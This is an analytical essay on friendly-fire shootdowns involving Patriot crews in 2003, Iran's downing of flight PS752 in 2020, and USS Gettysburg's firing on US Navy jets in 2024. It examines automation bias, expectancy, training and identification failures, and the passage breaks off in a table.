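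The briefing recommended that crews operate the system manually, that commanders avoid leaving batteries on their own, and that both rely more on procedures such as safe areas for friendly aircraft. It discussed the crews' thinking only when it said that their skills had decayed during 12 years of training for ballistic missiles. Lack of practice explains why crews failed to keep track of friendly aircraft better than it explains why they believed a false missile was real.

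The Defense Science Board criticised the equipment more bluntly. Mode IV had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the money and resolve to repair it. It also explained that small faults mattered because 41,000 flights and some 60 batteries gave Patriots millions of possible chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If every battery had seen every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and the two shootdowns would give an error rate of less than one in a million, compared with 18 per cent using a different denominator.

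Such a rare error is hard to prevent by improving a single component, so the Board wanted safe return corridors as well as a repaired Mode IV. But a corridor protects an aircraft only if the battery's crew know where it is, as the Tornado's loss showed.

The Board's other concern was the shared air picture. The links that passed data between Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft were inadequate, and so was the software for determining when two radars were tracking the same object, but planners tended to assume that both worked. A battery could be "very much alone", a description that fits the one that shot down the Tornado.

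It describes the Navy F/A-18's case less well, because there the batteries did share what they saw, which strengthened the error. A link to a different kind of sensor, such as a radar aircraft that had followed the jet since its bombing run, might have corrected it, while another link between Patriots could have spread it further.

The Board still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight of the intercepts, and the Board judged the ninth a probable success. Iraq fired at least 14 other missiles. Four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. According to the Arms Control Association, the Army gave no official explanation for not engaging the remaining nine, but implied that at least three were not heading for anything important.

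This success affects how much blame the automation deserves. The Board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. It considered this necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the war in Iraq, where a few missiles flew among thousands of friendly aircraft.

### How automatic operation became normal

Hawley traces the problem to Patriot's design. An engineer at the manufacturer told him the logic for automatic engagements came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a high risk of error was acceptable. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where the sky was crowded and the tracks were harder to tell apart.

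When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in 1991, when crews needed it against Iraq's Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each step. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. The Army was pleased with the automatic mode after the war, and then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. By 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to the CSET study *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

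Hawley's team called the underlying fault "undisciplined automation". Designers automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to the crew. According to Hawley, the designers paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train for them, or how reliable the crew and the computer would be together. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers assumed operators would catch these errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

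This criticism is strong because it doesn't depend on knowing what anyone in the battery was thinking. The developers could have checked their assumption before the war by showing trained crews a friendly jet labelled as a missile and counting how many fired.

### Supervising a machine instead of operating it

In *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), Hawley, Mares and Giammanco explain why a computer's errors are hard to catch. In older systems, an operator controlled the equipment directly and could see the results. In an automated system, a supervisor sees what the computer reports and acts by giving it instructions. If the computer's picture is wrong, the supervisor may have no other view of the event.

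They use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation. At step five the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at step six it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes correspond roughly to these two steps, so the choice of mode matters most when a crew is uncertain and does nothing.

Supervisors also have trouble staying alert, because even well-motivated people cannot watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. Vane described the problem to the laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, the crew have to recover their situation awareness, or knowledge of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

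A supervisor may need more expertise than an operator, because recognising a wrong answer requires knowing what the right one looks like. But supervisors get less practice, since the computer does the routine work. A reliable computer makes this worse, because people stop checking it and its rare failures do more damage. The Army introduced the computer because it was supposed to do the job better than people, and then asked people to correct it. Hawley and Mares call this situation a Catch-22.

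Having a person approve each launch doesn't solve the problem. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) count a firing decision as human control only if it results from conscious problem solving. Soldiers who simply follow the computer's recommendation don't meet that standard. Hawley later wrote that, in practice, the Army's requirement for human control could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

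### How drills taught crews to trust the computer

The board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills". The Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up the equipment, by having them repeat a fixed sequence until they got it right. Instructors and commanders then judged the crews on how well they performed it.

A theory that Hawley and his colleagues take from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explains why drills were poor preparation. Rasmussen divided work into practised movements, the use of known rules, and reasoning when no rule fits. Computers can perform most of the movements and apply many of the rules, which leaves people with the unfamiliar cases. Drills therefore gave Patriot crews practice mainly in the work that automation was taking over.

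Drills can also teach crews to trust the system's labels, even if no one tells them to. If every missile symbol in an exercise stands for a missile, a crew that stops to question one loses time and gains nothing. Instructors reward crews for accepting the label, and the crews have no way to learn how often it is wrong.

The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the most important positions, in the battery's control van and at the battalion's command post. The Army's history of the war recommended considering more senior officers for the batteries, though its stated reason was how quickly decisions had to be made against short-range missiles.

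How much difference better training could have made depends on how long the crew had to decide. Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds, but he gives no source, and the RAF Board's figure of about a minute is better supported. With only ten seconds, the crew could have made almost no use of expertise, and more of the blame would fall on the computer and the firing rules.

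Training also can't fully explain why some crews fired and others didn't, because the Alpha Battery officers who held fire on the night White died were in the same battalion as the crew who fired.

### Trust, vigilance and skill, but not anchoring

None of the public accounts from these reviews lists anchoring as a cause. The reviewers also did not ask whether crews would have judged the same data differently if the first label had been different. The table compares the causes they identified.

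| Review | Main faults | Diagnosis of the crews |
|---|---|---|
| Army briefing, 2003 | Unreliable electronic identification, poor communications | Skills for following aircraft had decayed |
| Army board of inquiry | Rote drills, "blind faith in technology" | Not expert enough for so lethal a weapon |
| Hawley's team, 2004 | Undisciplined automation, too little expertise | Automation bias, which the Army's own training had encouraged |
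| Defense Science Board, 2005 | Mode IV, weak shared air picture, largely automatic operation | Trained to trust the software |

Vane suspected a "lack of vigilance", but this explanation fits poorly if it means failing to notice something on a quiet screen. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw its symbol and sent an IFF query, and the command post reacted quickly to the F/A-18. Both noticed the track but accepted the wrong label for it. Vane's remark about a minute of panic fits better, because it concerns how fast a crew can work out what a new symbol means.

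The crews' trust in the computer is a better explanation, but it is partly a judgement made in hindsight. That trust was plainly unwarranted given what testers knew, but the crews had not received that information. Hawley's team took this into account and warned against blaming the operators too much. On this reading, the institution was biased towards trusting the computer before the operators were.

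The team's evidence is also limited because its members ran no experiment. Vane had asked them to explain how the Army had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable, rather than to analyse the incidents again, so their answer was likely to be about institutions.

Hawley had, however, written the first version of *The Human Side of Automation* in 1992, eleven years before the Patriot shootdowns. He never published it, but one of the Army's investigators read it after the war and told him it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". The version the public can check dates from 2005 and draws on later research. Hawley also concedes that specialists like him are good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make but poor at predicting when or how often.

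An experiment could separate trust from anchoring. One crew would see a contact labelled "missile" from the start, and another would see the same contact labelled "unknown" for a minute before the computer changed the label to "missile". If the decision to fire depends on trust in the computer, both crews should fire about equally often. If crews also anchor on the first label, the second crew should be slower to accept the change.

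Alpha Battery's experience came close to the second condition, because the symbol on its screen changed from "unknown" to a ballistic missile, and its officers held fire. Anchoring on "unknown" would explain their decision, but the extra time they had would explain it equally well. The reviewers did not examine which explanation was right.

### Patriot and Aegis

In a CSET study, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. Both systems can handle an engagement from identification to launch unless somebody stops them. According to the study, the Army organised itself around trust in the system, while the Navy organised itself around its sailors' judgement.

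On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors share the work of identifying a track, whereas a Patriot battery had two people in a van. The Aegis crew can also identify a track by hand even when an automatic function is on. Patriot crews had learned to trust their system, while a 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to send aircraft to look at a contact that didn't reply.

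Distrusting equipment isn't always safer. The same manual says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who followed this instruction would treat a silent airliner as hostile even while doubting the equipment. The instruction has a similar effect to the "unknown, assumed enemy" label that Iran Air 655 received three years earlier.

The CSET study uses the Vincennes to show that an organisation that favours human judgement can also fail. It states that Aegis identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft and that the crew did not recognise this. That goes too far, because Aegis could not recognise aircraft types. The crew misreported correct data but did not overrule a correct identification.

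The comparison therefore rests on one ship and two Patriot shootdowns, 15 years apart and against different supposed threats, so it can't show which approach is safer. But it does show that the false information came from different sources. On the Vincennes, people introduced it into a computer picture that was largely correct, while the Patriot crews accepted it from the computer. More scepticism about the computer would have helped only the Patriot crews.

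According to Hawley and Mares, the Army could learn from the Navy's research after the Vincennes that good decisions depend on situation awareness, which unskilled operators can't develop however good their displays are. Another lesson is that sailors need to practise adapting when a routine doesn't fit, and to train as teams. Hawley found no mention of the Vincennes when he reviewed some 20 years of the Army's own human-factors assessments of Patriot.

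### What the Army changed, and what it left alone

The laboratory had recommended giving soldiers effective control over firing decisions and developing more expert crews. Hawley's *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment* describes a three-year effort to put parts of this advice into practice and evaluate the results. The work eventually continued for five years.

An early trial of the changes was discouraging. The Army had written new Patriot software to correct many of the faults exposed by the war, and a unit began training on it in the autumn of 2005 for a formal test. The test also included a larger team at the battalion's command post, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. This team would make firing decisions in place of the two people in the van. The unit completed its training events, but its crews did not reach the required standard.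 During the test, simulated friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it, such as lost tracks and broken data links, were still far too common.

Hawley explains that the results were hard to interpret because, when undertrained crews make mistakes with new software, nobody can tell whether the software or the training is at fault. Testers rewrote some events to work around the crews' weaknesses, which made the test easier to complete but less informative. The request to release the software mostly left out the human problems.

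Part of the reason was administrative. When an Army test reveals faulty equipment, the programme's manager has to submit a plan for correcting it, and an evaluator monitors progress. The evaluator can also inform the commands responsible when a test reveals poor training, but they don't have to reply.

It did make one useful change to the controls. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. This setting replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby, which had failed on the night White died.

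If Hawley is right that the order to bring launchers to "ready" accidentally caused that launch, Weapon Safe would have prevented it. The tactical director might still have consented to a launch a few seconds later, since he believed the missile was real. Weapon Safe would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew that shot it down consented to the launch.

Training changed less. The laboratory and the air-defence school introduced soldiers from an operational unit to a different method, deliberate practice, in which trainees worked through difficult cases with expert instructors who gave them detailed feedback. The results were good, and Patriot units became able to acquire extra training equipment. But the Army did little to adopt the method, which Hawley's team considered more important than the equipment. After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing wrote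 that Patriot required a level of expertise "that exceeds the current Army training standard".

By January 2017, Hawley reported, the Army had made real progress. It had accepted that Patriot's computer is sometimes wrong and had added more oversight of decisions to fire. Courses covered incidents like those of 2003, and instructors showed trainees how to question the computer's classification. The Air Force still had to authorise any Patriot shot, a restriction dating from White's death. This protects friendly aircraft, but Hawley warned that there is often too little time to ask for authorisation before engaging a ballistic missile.

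Much of what he had criticised remained. Courses were not substantially longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, although his team had estimated that even competence took several years. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. This suggests crews had learned to recognise the 2003 errors without becoming much better at recognising new ones. Hawley and Mares had warned in 2007 that inserting copies of the wartime incidents into exercises would not be enough. Crews could also distrust the system too much, as Echo Battery's crew had when they ignored every missile on their screen. Hawley and Mares wanted training that would produce neither blind faith nor general mistrust.

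The Army has also worked on the shared air picture. Janes' *US Army wrapping up 'successful' IBCS limited user test* describes a New Mexico trial of the Integrated Battle Command System, a network that lets air-defence units exchange radar data. The network connected two Patriot radars and two Sentinel radars, which are a different type, with launchers and command centres across 70 kilometres. Mixing radar types is promising because a false track caused by interference between two Patriots is less likely to appear on a Sentinel too. In the test that Janes watched, the Army launched a target drone and a mock ballistic missile almost simultaneously. Both stood in for enemy weapons, so the test covered whether the network could hit its targets but not whether its crews would spare a friendly aircraft.

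## Ukraine International Airlines flight 752: a wrong bearing and an expected attack

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile operator shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737, about three minutes after it took off from Tehran. All 176 people aboard died. Like the Patriot crews, the operator was working from false data. However, his system showed a real aircraft at the wrong bearing without identifying it, and he concluded for himself that it was a threat.

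Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft. Iran's investigators then published an interim account, the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020), and a Final Report in March 2021. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, responded with its own report, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). The Canadian team drew on classified intelligence, public videos and weapons experts, but had no access to the launcher or its crew, so almost everything known about what happened inside the launcher comes from Iran.

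### How the display moved the aircraft

The launcher was a Tor-M1 (SA-15), a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles and can hit targets 12 to 16 kilometres away. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which is separate from Iran's regular army, had brought it to Bidkaneh, west of Tehran, at about midnight. According to the Final Report, the crew moved it 100 metres at 04:54, which left it out of alignment with north.

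A radar on a vehicle measures a target's direction relative to the vehicle. To get a compass bearing, the system adds the vehicle's stored heading. If that heading is wrong by 107 degrees, the figure in Iran's interim account, every bearing on the display is wrong by the same amount.

When the operator detected flight 752, it was at 143 degrees from the launcher, to the south-east, where the airport lies. The 107-degree error made it appear at 250 degrees, to the west-south-west. Its true course was 309 degrees, or north-west, but it appeared to be flying at 56 degrees, or north-east (309 plus 107, minus 360). A jet leaving Tehran's airport therefore looked like something flying towards Tehran from the direction of Iraq.

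The Iranian figures contain small discrepancies that do little to change the overall account. Binnie, writing for the defence publisher Janes, noticed that the interim report's text gave the false course as 52 degrees while its map gave 56, the figure the arithmetic gives. The Final Report put the misalignment at 105 degrees.

The misalignment rotated the radar picture but should not have affected distance, speed or height. The aircraft was flying towards the launcher, about 14 degrees off a direct line, so the operator correctly believed that something was approaching him but was mistaken about where it had come from.

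The misalignment may also have affected where the operator was looking. Crews often mark out a sector of the display to watch. Canada's experts thought that an operator assigned a sector facing Iraq could have become fixated on the targets in it. With the display turned by 105 degrees, a sector that appeared to face Iraq would have faced the airport, and departing airliners would have appeared where he expected an attack.

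### An alert for cruise missiles

At about 02:00 that morning Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American drone strike that killed General Qassem Soleimani. It expected the United States to strike back. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force, later said that the air-defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times and warned every unit. He said that units were at the highest level of alert and that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire". No American attack came, so the reports were false.

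The crew also had reason to fear for themselves, because an attacker usually strikes air defences first. A cruise missile flying at 500 miles an hour would cross the launcher's whole firing range in 54 to 72 seconds.

A track from the south-west fitted the warning well, but it could also have been an airliner. Twenty-one airliners had landed at the airport that morning, some from Najaf and Doha, which lie to the south-west and south of Tehran. But controllers had stopped using four airways near the Iraqi border at about 05:15. If the operator knew this, he had more reason to suspect a track from that direction an hour later. Neither government established what he had been told about civil traffic.

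### Forty-five seconds

The table gives the sequence in Tehran time. In the Canadian timeline, the detection time comes from Iran's interim report. The times of the attempted contact and first launch come from the Final Report, where they are two seconds earlier than in the interim report.

| Event | Iran's interim report | Canadian timeline | Seconds after detection (interim report) |
|---|---|---|---|
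| Operator detects the target | 06:13:56 | 06:13:56 | 0 |
| He tries to report it to the Coordination Center | 06:14:21 | 06:14:19 | 25 |
| First launch | 06:14:41 | 06:14:39 | 45 |
| First missile detonates | 06:14:59 | 06:14:56 | 63 |
| Second launch | 06:15:11 | 06:15:09 | 75 |
| Last contact with the second missile | 06:15:24 | 06:15:22 | 88 |
| Aircraft hits the ground | 06:18:23 | 06:18:23 | 267 |

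The Iranian investigators allowed for an error of three seconds either way, so the two versions agree. In both, the operator waited 20 seconds between trying to report the target and firing. Hajizadeh said the operator had "10 seconds" to decide. That may be how long it felt to the operator, or may cover only the last part of the wait, but it understates how long he had the target on his display.

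By Iran's account, the operator tried to send the target's details to the Coordination Center, the headquarters that was supposed to identify targets and authorise launches. The message never arrived and does not appear in the Center's recordings. The Canadian team could not confirm that he had tried. If he did, he had started the right check, and the Center might have told him about the airliner. A military coordination office had received the flight's request for clearance at 05:54, and a minute later the pilots had permission to start their engines.

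Under the procedure, an operator who could not reach the Center and had received no order to fire was not allowed to fire. The crew in the Tornado case was allowed to shoot because the target was labelled an anti-radiation missile, but here the operator still needed an order after labelling the target a threat. The operator's belief about the target therefore cannot fully explain the launch. The Canadian team thought it likely that Iran had delegated the authority to fire to a lower level than usual that night, but very unlikely that the operator had it.

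He also had time to reconsider after the first launch. The missile follows radar commands from the launcher, and experts told the Canadians that he could probably have stopped guiding it at any time until it reached the aircraft, about 17 seconds after launch. He then saw that the target was still flying, which did not help him identify it, and fired again.

It is unclear when he first labelled the aircraft a threat. The Canadian timeline puts the misidentification at 06:13:56, the moment of detection. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran listed his analysis of the target after the failed message but gave no time for it. On the Canadian timeline, he might have formed the belief early and held it for 45 seconds. On the Iranian account, he might have reached it only during the 20 seconds of silence, partly because he had received no reply.

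### How Iran divided the cause

The interim report describes a chain of four events: the misalignment, the failed message, the wrong identification and the launch without an order. The investigators wrote that nobody would have fired at the aircraft if any one of these had not happened. They thought the misalignment started the chain but did not excuse the rest. It made the operator considerably more likely to label the aircraft a "threat", but the operator could still have recognised it as an airliner.

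The Final Report kept this sequence but omitted the open airspace. Iran's military had rated as low the risk that a flight leaving Tehran would be mistaken for an enemy. The only precaution that applied to flight 752 was military approval of each departure. The investigators attributed this measure's failure to "unanticipated errors in threat identification". The military then repeated its assessment with those errors included and still concluded that the flight had been safe to operate. The report also suggested that the airline should have followed the news on social media and drawn its own conclusions.

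The Canadian team replied that events had proved the low rating wrong, but an unlikely event can still happen once. A better objection is that the failures in the chain were not independent. If each of four safeguards failed independently one time in a hundred, all four would fail together once in a hundred million. But the alert strained all of them at once. It was a reason to move launchers at night, it may have overloaded the communications network, and it left a frightened operator making a hurried judgement and tempted to shoot without permission. An assessment that treats such failures as independent will greatly underestimate the risk.

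Closing the airspace would have protected the passengers regardless of what the operator believed. American regulators had barred their own airlines from the Tehran region at 03:40, citing the danger of "miscalculation or misidentification". Ukraine was not on the distribution list for that notice, and the Canadians found no evidence that Iran had warned any airline before the flight left.

### What Canada found missing

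The Canadian team accepted much of the Iranian account. It thought the misalignment was likely and found no evidence that anyone had ordered or planned the shootdown. It mainly objected that Iran had blamed one operator and declared the military's role outside the scope of the investigation.

Iran gave no access to the launcher's recorders. A Tor-M1 normally has a crew of three or four, but Iran's account mentions only the operator. Iran did not describe his training, although the Canadians had unconfirmed information that he may have been an instructor on the system. It did not say whether his unit had received the airport's flight data. It also did not say whether other launchers had lost contact with their headquarters, which would be expected if the network was overloaded.

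The Canadians also doubted the account of the move, because a launcher that drives 100 metres under its own power doesn't usually need realigning. A launcher might need realigning after travelling by trailer with its power off, so the error could have dated from the arrival at midnight, but they could not confirm this either.

They were more sceptical of Iran's claim that the launcher was then on standby until 06:07, five minutes before the airliner left, which would be odd for a unit expecting an attack at any moment. The claim matters because, if it is true, there was no chance to notice the error when four other airliners took off on similar paths between 05:00 and 05:39. If the radar was on, each of them would also have seemed to come from the south-west, and the operator's superiors should have noticed that his reports didn't match their own picture.

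Court proceedings have not filled these gaps. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom filed their written case against Iran at the International Court of Justice in October 2024. Iran's objections to the court's jurisdiction suspended the arguments on the merits three months later, according to PS752 Justice, the association of victims' families. In a second dispute, the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization accepted jurisdiction in March 2025. Iran appealed, arguing among other things that the voting procedure had been unfair, according to a press release from the International Court of Justice (2025). The four states filed their response on 27 March 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026).

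These arguments are about who may hear the disputes, and no public evidence about the operator's display has emerged from them. Babel's *Iran appeals court decision to consider case on merits* quotes Iran's application as saying that its forces fired "inadvertently and due to human error", which has been Iran's position since January 2020. In August 2026 the families' association still listed both cases as active.

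### Did height, speed and climb contradict the label?

A cruise missile normally flies low and level. An airliner two minutes after take-off is climbing, and usually flies well below 500 miles an hour. The aircraft's true speed and climb were therefore evidence against identifying it as a cruise missile. Experts told the Government of Canada that the misalignment should not have altered the operator's impression of the target's speed or climb, but this does not establish what he could read from his console.

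| Cue | Affected by the misalignment? | What it pointed to | Did the operator have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing and course | yes | an approach from the direction of Iraq | yes, by Iran's account |
| Speed | no | something slower than a cruise missile | the display allowed at least a rough estimate; nobody has reported what he read |
| Height and climb | no | an aircraft gaining height | the radar could measure it; the precision of the display is unknown |
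| Transponder | no | a civil aircraft | it was working, but the launcher may have been unable to query it |
| Television camera | no | an aircraft with flashing lights | the type has one; whether anyone used it is unknown |
| Headquarters' air picture | no | a flight with military clearance | no, if the message failed |

The precision of the height display could have determined whether the operator could see the climb. An airliner climbing at 2,000 feet a minute gains 1,500 feet (about 450 metres) in 45 seconds. Over that time, a display in 100-metre steps would have changed four or five times, but one in one-kilometre steps might not have changed at all. If he began to analyse the target only after his message failed, the aircraft gained about 200 metres while he was deciding.

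The climb would also have been harder to interpret at the time than it seems now. An airliner arriving from the south-west would have been descending, so a climbing target there fitted neither a missile nor an arriving airliner. To identify it correctly, the operator would have had to suspect that the bearing was wrong.

The transponder may not have helped either. Russian IFF sets are known to send their queries in a different radio band from the one civil transponders use, so an airliner might not answer them. The Canadians could not establish whether this launcher had an IFF set. The camera may also have been of little help, because it was still dark and lights near the horizon could have hidden the aircraft's own.

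The Canadian team was not quite consistent about how well a Tor-M1 operator could tell a cruise missile from a large airliner. At one point it wrote that a system in good working order, properly used, should let him do so, but it later wrote that the system cannot easily make the distinction by itself, which is why armies connect it to a wider network. Both may be true if the distinction takes time and care. But the first statement implies more blame for the operator, while the second implies more for those who left him dependent on a single link to headquarters.

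### What this means for expectancy

Expectation very probably contributed to the error. On a quiet night, an operator with the same faulty display would have had little reason to take an unexplained track for a cruise missile. A different briefing might therefore have saved the aircraft.

It is harder to show that expectation biased him, because that would require evidence that he saw signs of an airliner and ignored or misread them. For Iran Air 655, investigators could compare the crew's reports with the ship's tapes, which showed the aircraft climbing when men had reported it descending. Neither government has published anything comparable for flight 752. By Iran's account, the only cue he certainly had was the bearing, which was wrong. An unbiased person with the same warnings, the same display and no answer from headquarters might also have thought an attack likely. The operator should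 still have held his fire, because the procedure required it.

The four earlier departures are a rough test of whether the misalignment and the expectation of an attack were enough to cause the launch. If the launcher was operating during those departures, as Canada says, the same false bearing and the same alert had already coincided several times that morning without a launch. The two would then not have been enough, and the failed message is more likely to have been the deciding factor. If the launcher was on standby, as Iran says, flight 752 was the first airliner to leave the airport after the operator's radar came on, and the misalignment and expectation may have been enough. The launcher's recorders should show which account is true.

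## USS Gettysburg in 2024 and the shootdowns of 2026

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets over the Red Sea as they were returning to their carrier. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile destroyed it. The second missile narrowly missed. The sailors on the cruiser mistook the jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement, had been attacking ships in the area for about a year.

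The Navy has published much more about this case than Iran has about flight 752. According to Marine Corps Times, Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw the investigation, which produced a 152-page report. The Navy released the report on 4 December 2025 but blacked out many of the conclusions, the names of those responsible and any punishments.

### A cruiser that had hardly worked with its carrier

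The Gettysburg ran air defence for the strike group of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Yet it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The group's ships had planned to train together for ten days, but the Navy cut the exercise to two because it was short of refuelling ships on the American East Coast, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) explains. One strike-group official told investigators that when something didn't work, there was no time to try it another way.

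The Gettysburg returned to the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the Truman launched its first strikes on Yemen, and took no part in planning them. Several people on watch in the cruiser's combat information centre did not understand the timing of the strikes, how the aircraft would return, or how the Houthis might respond. The Gettysburg also served as the strike group's air-defence commander, which gave it the most responsibility for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The air wing had written an air-defence plan for the night, but the air-defence commander had not fully approved it, and some units never received it.

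### The night of the attack

The strike aircraft took off at about 17:00 Greenwich time, three hours behind Yemen. Link 16, the data link American ships and aircraft use to share positions and identities, was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00.

The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Americans had expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones amid reports of more drones in the air, according to an official who spoke to TWZ for *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, told the investigators that this surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern.

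Commanders later ordered the defending jets back to the carrier. While the jets were returning, the watch changed in the cruiser's combat information centre. The crew reduced the main radar's coverage because a helicopter was landing on the ship, and did not restore it until shortly before the shooting. The ship's IFF system malfunctioned, as did the radar on the E-2D Hawkeye, the early-warning aircraft overhead, which might otherwise have filled the gap.

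The Gettysburg fired its first missile at 23:25, or 02:25 in Yemen, at a Super Hornet fitted out as a tanker, which was on its approach to the carrier. The pilot saw the launch and assumed that the missile was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards the jet. About a minute later the cruiser fired at a second Super Hornet, which had recently taken fuel from the first. The second jet's pilot switched on the afterburners to outrun the missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

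### From "unknown" to "missile"

The cruiser's screens first showed the jets as "unknown", which accurately reflected the information the ship's system had. The crew then concluded that the contacts were cruise missiles, and this second identification led to the shootdown. In the Tornado case, by contrast, the Patriot's computer had itself classified the aircraft as a missile.

The crew had shot at real missiles shortly before, and there was some confusion about whether the attack was over, according to Business Insider. The way the jets appeared may also have contributed. After reduced radar coverage, a contact can appear suddenly at short range. A jet coming in to land also descends towards the carrier, much as a missile aimed at it might. This is an inference, but it would help explain why the crew mistook three aircraft for missiles in quick succession.

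Two false beliefs made the conclusion seem much better supported than it was. Observers on the Gettysburg thought every friendly aircraft had landed. The watch also thought IFF and Link 16 were working, which the investigators called "expectation and false belief".

The table uses illustrative numbers to show how these beliefs together affect the chance that a track with no IFF reply is friendly. Suppose an unidentified track near the carrier is nine times as likely to be a jet as a missile while jets are still returning, and nine times as likely to be a missile as a jet once nearly all have landed. Suppose also that a missile never answers an IFF query, and that a friendly jet's reply fails to appear one time in 50 when the ship's IFF is working properly and one time in two when it is faulty.

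| | The crew think IFF is healthy | The crew know it is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| They know jets are still returning | 15 per cent | 82 per cent |
| They think nearly all have landed | 0.2 per cent | 5 per cent |

On these figures, only a crew that knew both facts would have thought the track was probably friendly. Neither a warning about IFF at the change of watch nor a correct count of the jets still in the air would have been enough alone. The crew could have reasoned correctly from what they believed and still been almost certain the track was a missile. However, the calculation leaves out every other cue, such as speed, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the investigators thought "multiple data points" should have shown the aircraft were friendly.

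The belief about returning jets is a case of expectancy, while the belief about IFF is closer to automation bias. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The reviewers of Patriot had found the same fault in Army crews, though those crews trusted a symbol on a screen, while the Gettysburg's sailors trusted the absence of an IFF reply.

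A firing rule may also have mattered. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, described it in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* in early 2025, before the investigation was finished. Citing unnamed sources, he wrote that ships under attack that night had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". If so, the label "unknown" was enough to permit a shot, and the crew's belief that they faced a missile mattered less. But the investigators later faulted the captain's decision to fire, so they evidently did not think the rules had required it.

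### Faults that the watch did not know about

The cruiser's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks. Sailors told the investigators that it sometimes left old replies on the screen, failed to show replies in Mode 5 (the encrypted successor to Mode IV), or failed to match replies to the tracks that the ship shared with others. Because the fault was on the ship, and not in an aircraft's transponder as in the Tornado shootdown, it could prevent the ship from identifying several friendly jets at once.

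The failures of Link 16 are harder to connect to the shooting. The long outage had ended more than two hours earlier, but the investigators listed a separate problem with the messages in which each aircraft on the link broadcasts its position and identity. Eyer writes that the jet was reportedly not transmitting on Link 16 at the time, and also that such messages tended to get stuck in the ship's computer. Either problem would have left the crew without the jet's identity, but at most one explains why this jet's messages were missing at that moment, because only messages that had been sent could get stuck.

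According to Eyer, the messages got stuck in one part of the Aegis software, known as command and decision. Identity reports from Link 16, Mode 5 replies and reports from the ship's electronic-warfare operators all passed through it. If Eyer is right, a fault there could block all three, so they were not independent checks.

Eyer writes that the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any missile launch and cannot fire at a target that gives a valid reply. This last safeguard protects a friendly aircraft only if its reply reaches the computer, so the fault that hid the jets' identity could also disable the safeguard.

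The Cooperative Engagement Capability, which lets ships and aircraft pool their radar data, was also not working that night, according to Eyer. He says the crew knew this and had not reported it. His account agrees with the investigators' findings about the faults in general. Many sailors had seen the IFF problems, but these were not properly reported up the chain of command, and the people on watch at 23:25 did not know that the system had failed.

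### Who knew better

The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. The table lists the people reported to have had some of that information. The first three rows come only from Eyer's unnamed sources.

| Who | What they knew | What became of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator on the Gettysburg | The jet had given a valid Mode 5 reply | The ship reduced its radar coverage, then detected the jet again and took it for a missile | Station HYPO |
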